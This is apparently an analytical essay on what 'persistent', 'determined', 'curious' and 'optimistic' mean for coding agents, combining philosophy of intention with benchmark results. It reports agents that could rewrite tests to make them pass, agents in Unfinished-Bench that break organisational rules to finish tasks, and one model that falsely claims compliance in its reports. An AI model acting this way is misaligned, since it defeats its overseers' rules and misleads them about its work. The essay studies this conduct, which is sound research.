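The extra condition matters for a coding agent with contradictory tests. Let $p$ be "all the tests pass". The agent could make $p$ true by rewriting the tests, so a fanatically committed agent may never form the belief that would release it, namely that $p$ is impossible. If its goal is relative to "the tests describe what the user wants", it can stop as soon as it finds the contradiction. If $p$ is instead "a function passes the tests as the user wrote them", then $p$ is impossible, and even a fanatical agent can stop once it realises this. So over-persistence, meaning continuing after the available evidence shows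 that the task cannot be done by permitted means, may come from the content of the goal as well as from too much commitment to it.

All these definitions assume that the agent has beliefs and goals. A developer who doubts this about her agent can still use a behavioural proxy, such as whether it usually stops only after writing that the task is finished or impossible.

### Bold and cautious agents

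Cohen and Levesque leave open how often a committed agent should check whether its goal still makes sense. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this in 1991 with simulated agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and later vanish. An agent scored points by planning a route to a hole and reaching it before it vanished. A bold agent followed its whole plan before planning again, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as a fraction of the points available.

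Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent much of their time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents did better, because bold ones kept walking towards holes that had disappeared and missed new ones nearby. As an invented example, suppose planning takes two units of time and each step takes one. A bold agent reaches a hole ten steps away in 12 units, but a cautious agent that plans before every step needs 30. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent scores. If it disappears after five, the bold agent spends the next seven units walking towards a hole that is no longer there.

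Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that replanned in response to particular events. Agents that replanned when their target vanished did better than agents that followed their plan blindly, which gives some practical support for letting an agent drop a goal it believes is impossible.

"Bold" also describes human character, but here it is defined exactly, by how many steps the agent takes before it replans, and nobody took it to mean courage. "Persistent" could work the same way if the people who use it defined it.

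The result doesn't transfer directly to coding agents. Their harness calls the model again after every tool result, so the model can reconsider at every step, though doing so uses some extra tokens. A codebase also rarely changes by itself while an agent is working on it, but the agent's evidence does change. Ten failed edits may show that an approach is hopeless, so boldness can be wasteful in debugging even when nothing else is changing the code.

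### What determination adds

It would be odd to call a bold Tileworld agent determined, and Richard Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* suggests a reason. Holton distinguishes resolutions from ordinary intentions. A person forms a resolution partly to withstand contrary inclinations that she expects to have later. Someone who means to go running at six knows she will want to stay in bed, and she resolves now so that the question will not be open then. For Holton, weakness of will is revising one's resolutions too readily, and strength of will is holding to them under pressure. Holding to a resolution can also go too far, and someone who went running on a broken ankle would just be stubborn.

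*In defense of a strong persistence requirement on intention* describes a range of philosophers' views on how firmly a rational person must hold to an intention. At one end, Bratman thinks it is irrational to abandon an intention except for an alternative that one's reasons support better. At the other, Sergio Tenenbaum denies any requirement to persist. John Broome, Luca Ferrero and Sarah Paul defend positions in between. The paper defends Bratman's view but rejects his argument for it, and offers a new one about the kind of commitment that intending involves.

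The difference shows when two options are equally good. Suppose an agent begins a program with one library and then switches to another that is equally suitable. Under Bratman's requirement, the switch is irrational. Someone who rejects the requirement can still object to an agent that switches every hour, because it will never finish the program, but has no reason to object to a single switch. The dispute is about what is rational, so settling it would not let the developer predict what her agent will do.

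Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul examine another threat to long projects in their 2019 paper "Grit". People often give up because they lose confidence, even when nothing else tempts them, and the setbacks that discourage them are real evidence that they may fail. A novelist whose book has been rejected thirty times has some reason to expect another rejection. Morton and Paul argue that a gritty person may reasonably require more evidence than a detached observer would before she lowers her expectation of success. Whether this is rational depends partly on her usual circumstances.

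A simple calculation illustrates how much room there is for such a policy. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a bug is one the agent can fix, and that each attempt at a fixable bug has a 10% chance of working. After $n$ failures, the probability that the bug is fixable is

$$P_n = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9^n}{0.8 \times 0.9^n + 0.2}.$$

The probability that the bug is fixable falls to 58% after ten failures and 8% after thirty-six, when the next attempt has less than a 1% chance of success. A critic of Morton and Paul could say that grit is unreasonable here, because anyone who puts the probability above 8% has made a mistake. But people seldom know the true probabilities. If each attempt at a fixable bug had only a 2% chance of working, the probability that the bug was fixable would still be 66% after thirty-six failures. Two sensible people can disagree about whether 8% or 66% is closer to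 the truth. The gritty one, who favors 66%, could still have poor grounds for a thirty-seventh attempt, since its chance of success would be only about 1.3%, unless attempts take little effort or the goal is very valuable.

The point about normal circumstances is relevant to how developers train coding agents. Chang and colleagues removed every task that their model never solved, so every remaining task could be solved. If the starting probability that a task is solvable is 100%, no number of failures lowers it. An agent perfectly adapted to such training would therefore treat thirty-six failures as no evidence that a task was impossible, which would be a mistake when two tests contradict each other. Experiments are needed to find out whether training has this effect. Whether an agent has any expectation of success also matters, because calling it "optimistic" implies that it does.

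### An agent that never tires

Can an agent have determination if failure doesn't wear it down? Such an agent would be as ready to continue after the thirty-sixth failure as after the first, and it would never be tempted to quit.

Holton's account suggests an argument that the imagined agent can't show determination. A determined person holds to her goal despite something that pulls her away from it, such as tiredness, boredom, fear or the appeal of doing something else. The imagined agent has nothing like this to resist. Carrying on would seem to take no willpower on its part, just as staying sober takes none for a man who dislikes the taste of alcohol.

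*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that machines could pursue objectives doggedly without a human-like feeling of determination, just as the computer Deep Blue played chess without a human-like passion for the game. It also argues that very hard problems, such as curing ageing, would probably require AIs that are dogged in this way. Even if this is right, the usefulness of dogged behaviour doesn't settle whether "determined" is the right word for it.

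The obvious reply to the argument is that people can be determined without temptation. A mathematician who loves her problem and never wants to work on anything else might spend nine years on it, through several failed proofs and offers of easier work. We would call her determined, even after learning that she had enjoyed every day. Having obstacles to get past and other options to turn down seems to be enough. The man who dislikes alcohol is different because nothing makes sobriety difficult for him. Even a tireless coding agent has obstacles, namely failed tests, and other options, such as ending the run, reporting a partial result or rewriting the tests.

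Continuing despite obstacles can't be enough for determination, though. A script that stops after 37 attempts continues through 36 failures, but nobody would call it determined, because it can't take another option even if one is available. The reply therefore needs the stronger condition that the agent could take the alternatives and would in suitable circumstances.

The developer can test for that by giving the agent a tool that marks a task as blocked and moves on to the next one. If the agent tries a new approach instead of using the tool after thirty failures on a solvable task, but uses the tool once it finds that two tests contradict each other, it is behaving much as a determined and sensible person would. If it never uses the tool, she has little reason from the log to think it is more determined than the script.

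Real agents may also not be tireless in the way the argument assumes. If a long record of failures in the prompt makes a model more likely to write a message ending its work, the model does have something to overcome, though it has not overcome it if it continues only because it is re-prompted.

The reply is right about determination as a disposition, since a person can have it without being tempted. The original argument is more convincing about admiration. We admire somebody who finishes a marathon in pain partly because of what she endured. When a company calls its agent determined, readers may extend some of that admiration to the agent. A tireless agent hasn't earned it, even if every prediction based on the word comes true.

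### Persistence as a dimension of agency and as a count

Two recent definitions are meant to make persistence measurable, whether or not it is admirable. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) treat goal persistence as one of three dimensions of agency, along with preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks) and independent operation (working without repeatedly asking for clarification). An agent has goal persistence to the extent that it keeps pursuing its core goal despite obstacles and adapts its strategy when its first approaches fail. Boddy and Joseph propose measuring goal persistence from patterns inside the model and adjusting it with a slider, but they report no experiments.

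Boddy and Joseph also want to measure agency separately from intelligence, which their definition makes difficult. An agent that can't think of a second way to fix a bug will seem less persistent than one that can, even if it is just as committed to fixing it. The definition also doesn't include a point at which the agent should stop. Cohen and Levesque's agent can drop a goal it believes is impossible, but an agent that kept adapting its strategy to an impossible task would presumably score very high on Boddy and Joseph's scale.

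Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, define quantitative goal persistence as continuing until an external checker has confirmed enough distinct valid items. If $D_t$ is the set of distinct items that the agent has submitted by step $t$, and $V(x)$ is 1 when the checker accepts item $x$, a run is complete if and only if

$$|\{x \in D_t : V(x) = 1\}| \geq N,$$

where $N$ is the number that the user asked for. The agent must get there within a fixed budget of steps. Belief doesn't come into it. An agent that stops at 90 items out of 100, sincerely convinced that it has finished, has kept a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense but fails by this measure.

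Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, PushBench, around the definition. In 36 tasks, the agent must find 10, 25, 50 or 100 items of a given kind in a code repository and submit their identifiers, with a limit of between 30 and 180 steps. In another 24, it must complete between 3 and 20 small jobs from a backlog, such as checking a field in a data file. Cai and colleagues kept the items fairly easy so that failures would not simply reflect a lack of skill.

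They ran three OpenAI models in two basic agent programs, and varied the part of the harness that controls the run. A standard controller let the agent stop when it chose to. A gated one refused to let it stop before it had reached the target. A tracking controller also recorded the agent's searches and submissions, filtered out duplicates and directed it to pages that it hadn't seen. The success rates on the search tasks for one of the two programs, LangGraph, were as follows:

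| Model | Standard | Gated | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 8% | 3% | 72% |
| gpt-4.1 | 31% | 39% | 72% |
| gpt-5.4 | 17% | 22% | 78% |

Preventing the agents from stopping made little difference here. With gpt-5.4, it raised the proportion of duplicate submissions from 66% to 74%. On the backlogs, gpt-5.4 in the other agent program stopped early in 46% of runs under the standard controller and never under the gated one, but it completed no jobs under either. Removing the option to stop made the runs longer without making the agent any better at pursuing the goal. With tracking, the agents finished between 25% and 50% of the backlogs, and the smallest model, gpt-4.1-mini, did best.

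The tracking controller's success shouldn't count as persistence in the model, because the controller contributed to it. When Cai and colleagues tested its components separately with gpt-4.1, filtering duplicates did no better than gating, and keeping a record of which pages the agent had seen brought success to 44%. Success reached 72% only with the addition of a buffer for submitting documents that had already turned up in searches.

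Memory alone sometimes helped nearly as much. With gpt-5.4, two general-purpose memory systems reached 72% on the search tasks, even though the agent could stop at any time. With gpt-4.1-mini, the same systems reached only 0% and 6%. So at least for the stronger model, many of the failures seem to come from losing track of what it had done rather than from a lack of commitment to the goal.

Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial products, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with gpt-5.4. Both completed seven of nine search tasks with a target of 50 items, but only three of nine with a target of 100. Adding an explicit checklist to the prompt changed neither result. Cai and colleagues see the drop as a failure of persistence at high counts, but a higher target would lower the success rate even if the agents were equally reliable throughout. An agent with a 7/9 chance of getting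 through each set of 50 items should complete about 60% of the longer tasks, or five or six out of nine, and would complete three or fewer about one time in eleven. All four combinations of product and prompt gave the same result, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but only slightly, because they all used the same nine tasks.

PushBench also can't detect over-persistence. Cai and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that an agent could finish, so an agent that never stopped on its own wouldn't score lower for it. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent would stop when two tests contradict each other.

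## What curiosity and optimism require

Engineers have given "curious" and "optimistic" technical meanings, much as Kinny and Georgeff did with "bold". A company could truthfully advertise an agent with the technical property as curious, while customers understood the word in its ordinary sense. So for both words, we need to know how much of the ordinary claim the technical property supports.

### Wanting to know

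A curious person wants to find something out, at least partly for its own sake. Someone who reads a timetable because she has a train to catch isn't showing curiosity, but someone who reads the timetable of a railway that no longer runs probably is. Curiosity about a question normally ends when the person learns the answer, and it may also fade when she realises that nobody can find out.

Psychologists have described curiosity in similar terms. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, summarise Daniel Berlyne's view that curiosity is a drive triggered by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity, which create uncertainty. On this view, curiosity is a disposition to act in ways that would reduce that uncertainty.

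A coding agent opens dozens of files in a typical run, but it needs their contents to do its task, so opening them is poor evidence of curiosity. It would be better evidence if the agent fixed a bug and then, with budget left, looked into an odd but harmless log line that nobody had asked about. Even that would show little if its standing instructions told it to investigate anomalies.

### A reward for prediction error

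The technical notion comes from reinforcement learning, where it solves a practical problem. An agent that scores a point only at the far end of a maze may never get there by random moves, and then it has nothing to learn from. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, added a reward that the agent's own software computes, and called it curiosity. After each action $a_t$, the software does the following:

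1. It converts the screens before and after the action, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, into lists of numbers called features, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
2. A neural network, the forward model, predicts the new features from the old ones and the action. Its prediction is $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
3. The agent receives a reward in proportion to the squared error of the prediction,

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2_2,$$

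where $\eta$ is a positive scaling factor.

The forward model keeps learning, so a place that the agent visits often becomes predictable and stops producing reward. The agent then gets more reward by going somewhere new. With no other reward, Pathak and colleagues' agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the method in 54 environments, mostly Atari games. In most games, the agents' scores rose even though the scores were never part of the reward. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

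Pathak and colleagues saw that if the software predicted raw pixels, an agent watching leaves in a breeze would keep earning rewards forever, because the leaves' movement never becomes predictable. They therefore had the software predict features instead, and trained those features on a separate task, working out from two successive screens what action the agent had taken in between. Information about the leaves doesn't help with that task, so nothing in the training leads the features to include it.

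### The noisy television

This works only for noise that the agent can't influence. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Without the television, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents with the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the television drastically slowed their learning, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

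An invented example shows why. Each change of channel displays a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, so the best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent watches. A new room gives an error of 1 on the first visit, and the error halves on each later visit. By the fourth visit, the reward from the room is 0.125, half the reward from the television.

Wasting time on useless things doesn't count against calling the agent curious, since the woman with the old timetable does that too. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) even reserves "curiosity-driven" for an agent that gathers information indiscriminately, and warns that such an agent may spend its lifetime on irrelevant information.

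The more serious problem is that the agent is rewarded for failing to predict, so it loses the reward as it learns. In most places this makes no difference, because the agent can learn about whatever it can't yet predict. The television is an exception, where the agent keeps watching although there is nothing to learn. A curious person might watch for a while too, but she would lose interest once she understood that the channels were random. So the failure does count against calling the agent curious, because it is inaccurate to say that the agent wants to know when it is only attracted to what it can't predict.

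Rewarding an agent for errors that shrink over time avoids the objection. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this remedy, the first proposed, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. In the example, the agent would receive 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 for the room as its error fell, and nothing for the television. Pathak and colleagues knew of this idea but thought nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure such progress. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes one and tests it on a 30-by-30 grid, half of which shows random patterns.

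An agent with this disposition would leave the television because it had stopped learning, which is much closer to how curiosity works in people. The agent could still value exploration for its own sake even if engineers added the reward because exploration is useful, since the engineers' reasons need not be the agent's. Evolution presumably favoured curiosity in people because it was useful, yet people want to know things they will never use.

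### Curiosity in language models

A typical coding agent receives no such reward while it works, and its weights don't change. Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, conclude that current language-model agents explore "stochastically". The agents' actions vary because software samples the model's outputs at random and the context grows. Under Amayuelas and colleagues' definition, a curious system must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions during the run, choose actions that it expects will improve them, and retain the improvement beyond the context window. Open-ended curiosity also requires it to choose its own questions.

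They illustrate the difference with two agents investigating a new material. One generates many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment it expects to learn the most from.

Choosing actions for what they would teach is surely central to curiosity in the ordinary sense too, but retaining what was learned is not. A man with severe amnesia can be eager to hear an answer he will forget within the hour. An agent's predictions may also improve while its weights stay fixed, since reading one error message may help it predict the next. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether processing within the context could provide some of what curiosity requires. Their argument is therefore stronger as a warning against assuming that varied behaviour is curious than as a proof that no current agent is curious.

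Some of the rewards called curiosity that developers use to train language models have little to do with investigating anything. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists six methods that adapt the older rewards, and raises the question of what could count as novelty for a model that has already trained on so much text. One of the six adds a reward for responses to which the model assigns low probability. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this measures the model's own output, not anything in its environment.

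Other researchers have measured curiosity through conversation. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as asking questions that bring out gaps in knowledge, assumptions and alternatives. In four sets of conversations, only 17–28% of the questions models asked were of this kind. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared how models and people in different countries express curiosity, and found that the models came closest to Western styles. These measurements are useful for designing a conversational partner, but they are weak evidence about wanting to know, since a doctor working through a checklist also asks about gaps and assumptions.

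### Choosing what to learn

A more informative test lets the model decide what to find out. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, used a game that 175 people had already played. The player brews potions by choosing two or four ingredients in the right order. On each of 144 trials, the player picks one of six potions as the goal, tries a recipe and learns whether it worked. Some recipes help with others. Afterwards there is a surprise test on all six potions, so a player who has brewed one potion over and over does badly. Nobody paid the people to learn the recipes. The researchers turned the game into text and ran five models on it 50 times each, with these average results:

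| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same goal again | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Spread of goals (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Correct while learning | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct in the test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

The entropy is 0 if the player always picks the same potion and about 1.79 if it picks all six equally often. GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept using it. Its test score of 22% is not far above the 17% that a player would get by knowing only one recipe in six. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step lowered its entropy further, to 0.04. The newer GPT-5.4, which used the same kind of web page as the human players, also tended to repeat a recipe, even when it was wrong.

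This is evidence against calling GPT-5 curious in this setting, since it had over a hundred chances to try the other potions without penalty. Training on tasks with checked answers may have made it likely to continue text about a game by getting the right answer as often as possible. That would explain the lack of exploration, which would still count against calling GPT-5 curious here.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's breadth is harder to interpret, because an agent would learn all six recipes whether it wanted to know them or expected a test. Telling the model in half the runs that the game ended with the last trial and no test would follow might distinguish these explanations. The human participants were university students and might well have suspected a test too.

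Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the same potion although the recipes it tried were nearly always wrong. An observer could describe this behavior as either determined or incurious. The model's difficulty was partly specific to the potions. When Molinaro and colleagues renamed them as acrobatic moves, its success rate while learning rose from 7% to 45%, though it repeated its goals just as often.

They also ran a game about staying with a goal. The player fills a fishing net with crabs, octopuses or fish, but switching to another animal empties the net. The number of each animal on offer changes from trial to trial, sometimes so sharply that switching is the better choice even when the net is half full. From each player's choices, the researchers calculated how large the advantage of switching had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to stay. This indifference point is 0 for an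 optimal player, and higher values mean staying too long.

People averaged 3.17, GPT-5 4.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and Qwen3 32B 2.67. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, averaged −1.68, which means it switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each, so no average could be calculated for it.

GPT-5 lost fairly little through its extra commitment, filling 36.7 nets on average, against 38.6 for people. Its behaviour isn't over-persistence in the strict sense, because a player who stays can still fill the net, only more slowly than with another animal. Qwen3 32B filled 34.1 nets despite having nearly the same indifference point as people, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it did switch. Gemini 2.5 Pro could resemble people because of its training data, since the original results were public.

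### Three kinds of optimism

Calling an agent "optimistic" might mean that it overestimates its chance of success, that it doesn't lower the estimate when it fails, or that it follows a rule favouring options it has hardly tried. An agent can have any of these properties without the others.

Engineers call the favouring of untried options "optimism in the face of uncertainty". A standard version is the rule UCB1, for repeated choices between options whose success rates are unknown. After $n$ trials in total, of which $n_j$ were of option $j$ with average result $\bar{x}_j$, the rule picks the option with the highest score

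$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}.$$

Suppose that after 100 trials, option A has an average of 0.6 over 90 trials and option B has 0.5 over 10. Their scores are

$$0.6 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{90}} \approx 0.92 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{10}} \approx 1.46,$$

so the rule picks B. This involves no prediction that B is better. On the evidence so far, A has the higher average. The score of 1.46 can't be an expected success rate either, because no success rate exceeds 1. The added term is large only because B has had few trials. If B then failed eleven times in a row, its score would drop below A's and the rule would go back to A.

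A person who chose this way might say, "B is probably worse, but I'd like to be sure." That sounds more like curiosity than optimism, although she wants the information so that she can succeed later. So the technical property supports the claim that an agent tends to try neglected options, but not the claim that it expects to succeed.

### Do agents overestimate their chances?

In recent measurements, agents usually overestimate the chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a second agent using the same model how likely each finished change was to be correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the actual success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

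A model can be overconfident about its own work without being optimistic in general, so the researchers also asked models to assess one another's changes. GPT's estimates were 23 percentage points higher for its own changes, but Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's. The models were overconfident in every pairing, so a bias towards their own work can't explain the overall pattern.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, give some reason to think that a model's stated probability of success is more than text produced on request. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each worth a dollar for success and minus a dollar for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. The models could decline a contract. Their decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, and the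 high probabilities led them to take bad bets. For these models, the stated estimate at least partly guides their decisions, as an expectation does in a person.

### Testing the claim about the thirty-seventh attempt

Canyon Road's agent was supposedly as optimistic on its thirty-seventh attempt as on its first. If this describes the agent's estimates of its chance of success, they should stay level as failures accumulate. The contracts partly test this, because the models saw their earlier results before each new decision. All of them stayed overconfident, but they differed in how much they revised their estimates. GPT-4.1's average estimate hardly changed over the nine contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimate somewhat and became much more selective, accepting about half of the contracts from the fifth one on.

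Other experiments followed estimates within a single task. Barkan and colleagues asked for one after every tool call on 499 programming tasks, and the averages for all the Claude Sonnet models rose as the work went on. They rose even on tasks that the models went on to fail, only more slowly. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend at the 25%, 50% and 75% points of a run:

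| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

By the last of these points, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates were too pessimistic. They also fell by almost the same amount in successful and failed runs, so the drop doesn't show that the model had recognised which runs were going badly.

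The two experiments differed in their models, their tasks and who made the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record so far and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found that stated confidence exceeded success rates, suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. This would help explain why the working agents grew more confident and the separate agents less so, but nobody has yet tested it by changing only who is asked.

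The same model could even look like an optimist or a pessimist depending on what it read. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average estimate of 17% when it read three-quarters of a run, and 61% when it saw the finished change without the history. A company that called this model optimistic without mentioning the conditions would leave out most of what determines the estimate.

Research agents' confidence can rise or fall as they work. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at each step as they worked on web searches and other hard questions, with up to 80 tool calls per run. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of a run when the answer was right, and 6 points lower when it was wrong. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence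 fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it found a promising name.

An agent's confidence halfway through a run was a weak predictor of how the run would end, and Li and colleagues think this is because agents often change direction. On the main web-search benchmark, their software detected at least one change of direction in 87% of runs. An agent that has just dropped a failed line of search may have good reason to become more confident again, so high confidence late in a run isn't always a refusal to learn from failure.

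However, the number of steps an agent has taken is evidence about whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compared two ways of telling successful attempts from failed ones, using a small model on simulated household tasks. Each was scored by how often it ranked a random step from a successful attempt above a random step from a failed one, so guessing would score 50%. The agent's stated confidence scored 74%, and a rule that ranked early steps above late ones scored 82%. An agent as confident at step thirty-seven as at step one would be ignoring evidence that its attempt is more likely to fail.

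So the claim isn't true of agents in general. Across the contracts, average estimates stayed nearly level for GPT-4.1 but rose or fell for other models. None of these experiments had an agent retry one failing task dozens of times, as in the case Canyon Road describes. The developer could test that case by asking her agent before each attempt how likely that attempt is to pass. In the earlier example of a bug that was probably fixable, the correct answer falls from 8% before the first attempt to about 0.8% before the thirty-seventh. If her agent gave the same figure both times, it would be failing to revise its estimate, but it would not be optimistic if that figure were 1%.

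She shouldn't infer the agent's estimate of its chance of success from whether it keeps working. Claude Opus 4.5's runs continued past the 75% point, where a second agent on the same model gave them an average 17% chance of success. She also shouldn't rely on cheerful messages such as "This should fix it!" unless she has checked that they become rarer when the agent states a low probability of success.

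## Experiments on persistence: what comes from the model and what from its setup

Some agents keep working because their developers have told them to. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, from 2025, recommends including three reminders in every agent's prompt. One is a completion instruction, which tells the agent to "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" and to end its turn only when it is sure that it has solved the problem. The other two tell it to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call.

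OpenAI reports that the three reminders together raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by "close to 20%", which could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score. OpenAI attributes 4% to planning alone and gives no separate figure for the completion instruction. A higher score also doesn't show that the agent made more attempts, since it may have checked its work before stopping, as LangChain's agent did in its new harness.

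The prompt behind OpenAI's best score also includes the statement, in capitals, that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet. This is reasonable on a benchmark of bugs that people have already fixed. But under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent can drop a persistent goal once it believes the goal is impossible, and this statement makes that belief less likely. If a developer copies it into the prompt for a task with contradictory tests, she gives her agent false information as well as an order.

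OpenAI's models have varied from release to release in how far they carry on without such prompting. The *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers developers a block of text labelled "persistence" for making the model hand back to the user less often. The *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warns that GPT-5.1 may stop before it has a complete solution, and calls this "promptable". OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6 Astra says the model is more likely to ask a question, and so may stop where the user expects it to persist. GPT-6.2 may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and OpenAI advises letting it keep working on longer tasks.

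These are a vendor's working notes, without figures, but they suggest that models differ by default and that a few sentences can change how a model behaves. Measuring each influence requires changing either the model or the setup while keeping the other the same.

### Tasks that an agent should leave unfinished

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did both in *Unfinished-Bench*, using 97 simulated office scenarios set in seven invented organisations. In each one, a user hands over a task and goes away. Completing the whole task would break a rule that the user has no authority to lift. For example, a payment might need two signatures and have only one. Everyone who could approve it is away until the run ends, and the agent cannot send them a request. The best it can do is finish the permitted part, stop and report.

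The researchers wrote three versions of each scenario. The document version puts the rule in an internal procedure that the task refers to, the user version puts the same rule in the request itself, and the control version has no rule. Agents went ahead in 64% to 94% of the control runs, depending on the model, so when they held back in the other versions, general caution was usually not the only reason. A program counted a violation whenever the agent changed something the rule protected.

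Every task with a rule ran once with a group of persistence settings off and once with them on. Turning them on did three things:

1. It kept the completion instructions that the harness, Hermes Agent, normally includes in its system prompt.
2. It added a sentence to the user's request telling the agent to see the task through and not leave it unfinished.
3. It made the harness re-prompt the agent, up to six times, whenever it stopped before the task was complete. Each re-prompt began with a notice that it did not come from the user.

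Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, in 13,968 runs. The settings raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% for rules in documents and from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules in the user's request. The table shows the average over all the models and the results for six of them. The last column is the median over the document and user tasks.

| Model | Document rule, settings off | Document rule, settings on | User's rule, settings on | Tool calls per run, settings on |
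|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 15.5% | 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 12.4% | 30 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.0% | 72.2% | 12.4% | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 1.5% | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 51 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 65 |
| All twelve | 32.2% | 43.6% | 8.5% | 41 |

The agents had nearly always seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of document violations with the settings on, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Another model, acting as a judge, read a sample of 98 of these runs and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before acting. In 12 of 20 judged violations, Gemma 4 26B falsely stated in its final report that it had complied, so a developer who compiles a behaviour record from such reports will miss many violations.

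With the settings on, the models broke document rules in 1.0% to 89.7% of their runs. Part of this range may come from the prompts, because Hermes Agent gives different model families different completion instructions, and the two gpt-oss models received an extra block of them. Turning the settings off removed that text, but the rates still ranged from 0.5% to 66.0%. Six models broke the rules in at least half of their runs, and the other six in no more than about 6%. The requests also differed in that four models were instructed to reason with medium effort and the two Qwen models had a limit on output length. But of the six models with neither, three were in each group, so these differences can't explain the split.

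The persistence settings multiplied the odds of a violation, $p/(1-p)$, by between two and three in both groups. Among the frequent rule-breakers, the average violation rate rose from 61% to 80%, which raised the odds from about 1.6 to 4.0. Among the others, it rose from 3.4% to 7.1%, which raised the odds from about 0.035 to 0.077. Odds are a better comparison here than percentage points, which are misleading near zero. The odds differed between the groups by a factor of around fifty. This is only a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that the choice of model mattered far more than the persistence settings.

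The setup as a whole can matter about as much as the model. With the settings on, gpt-oss-120b violated 89.7% of rules when they appeared in documents and 15.5% of the same rules when they appeared in the user's request, so the odds of a violation also differed by a factor of nearly fifty. Moving a rule into the request made about as much difference as switching from a typical model that often broke rules to one of the more careful models.

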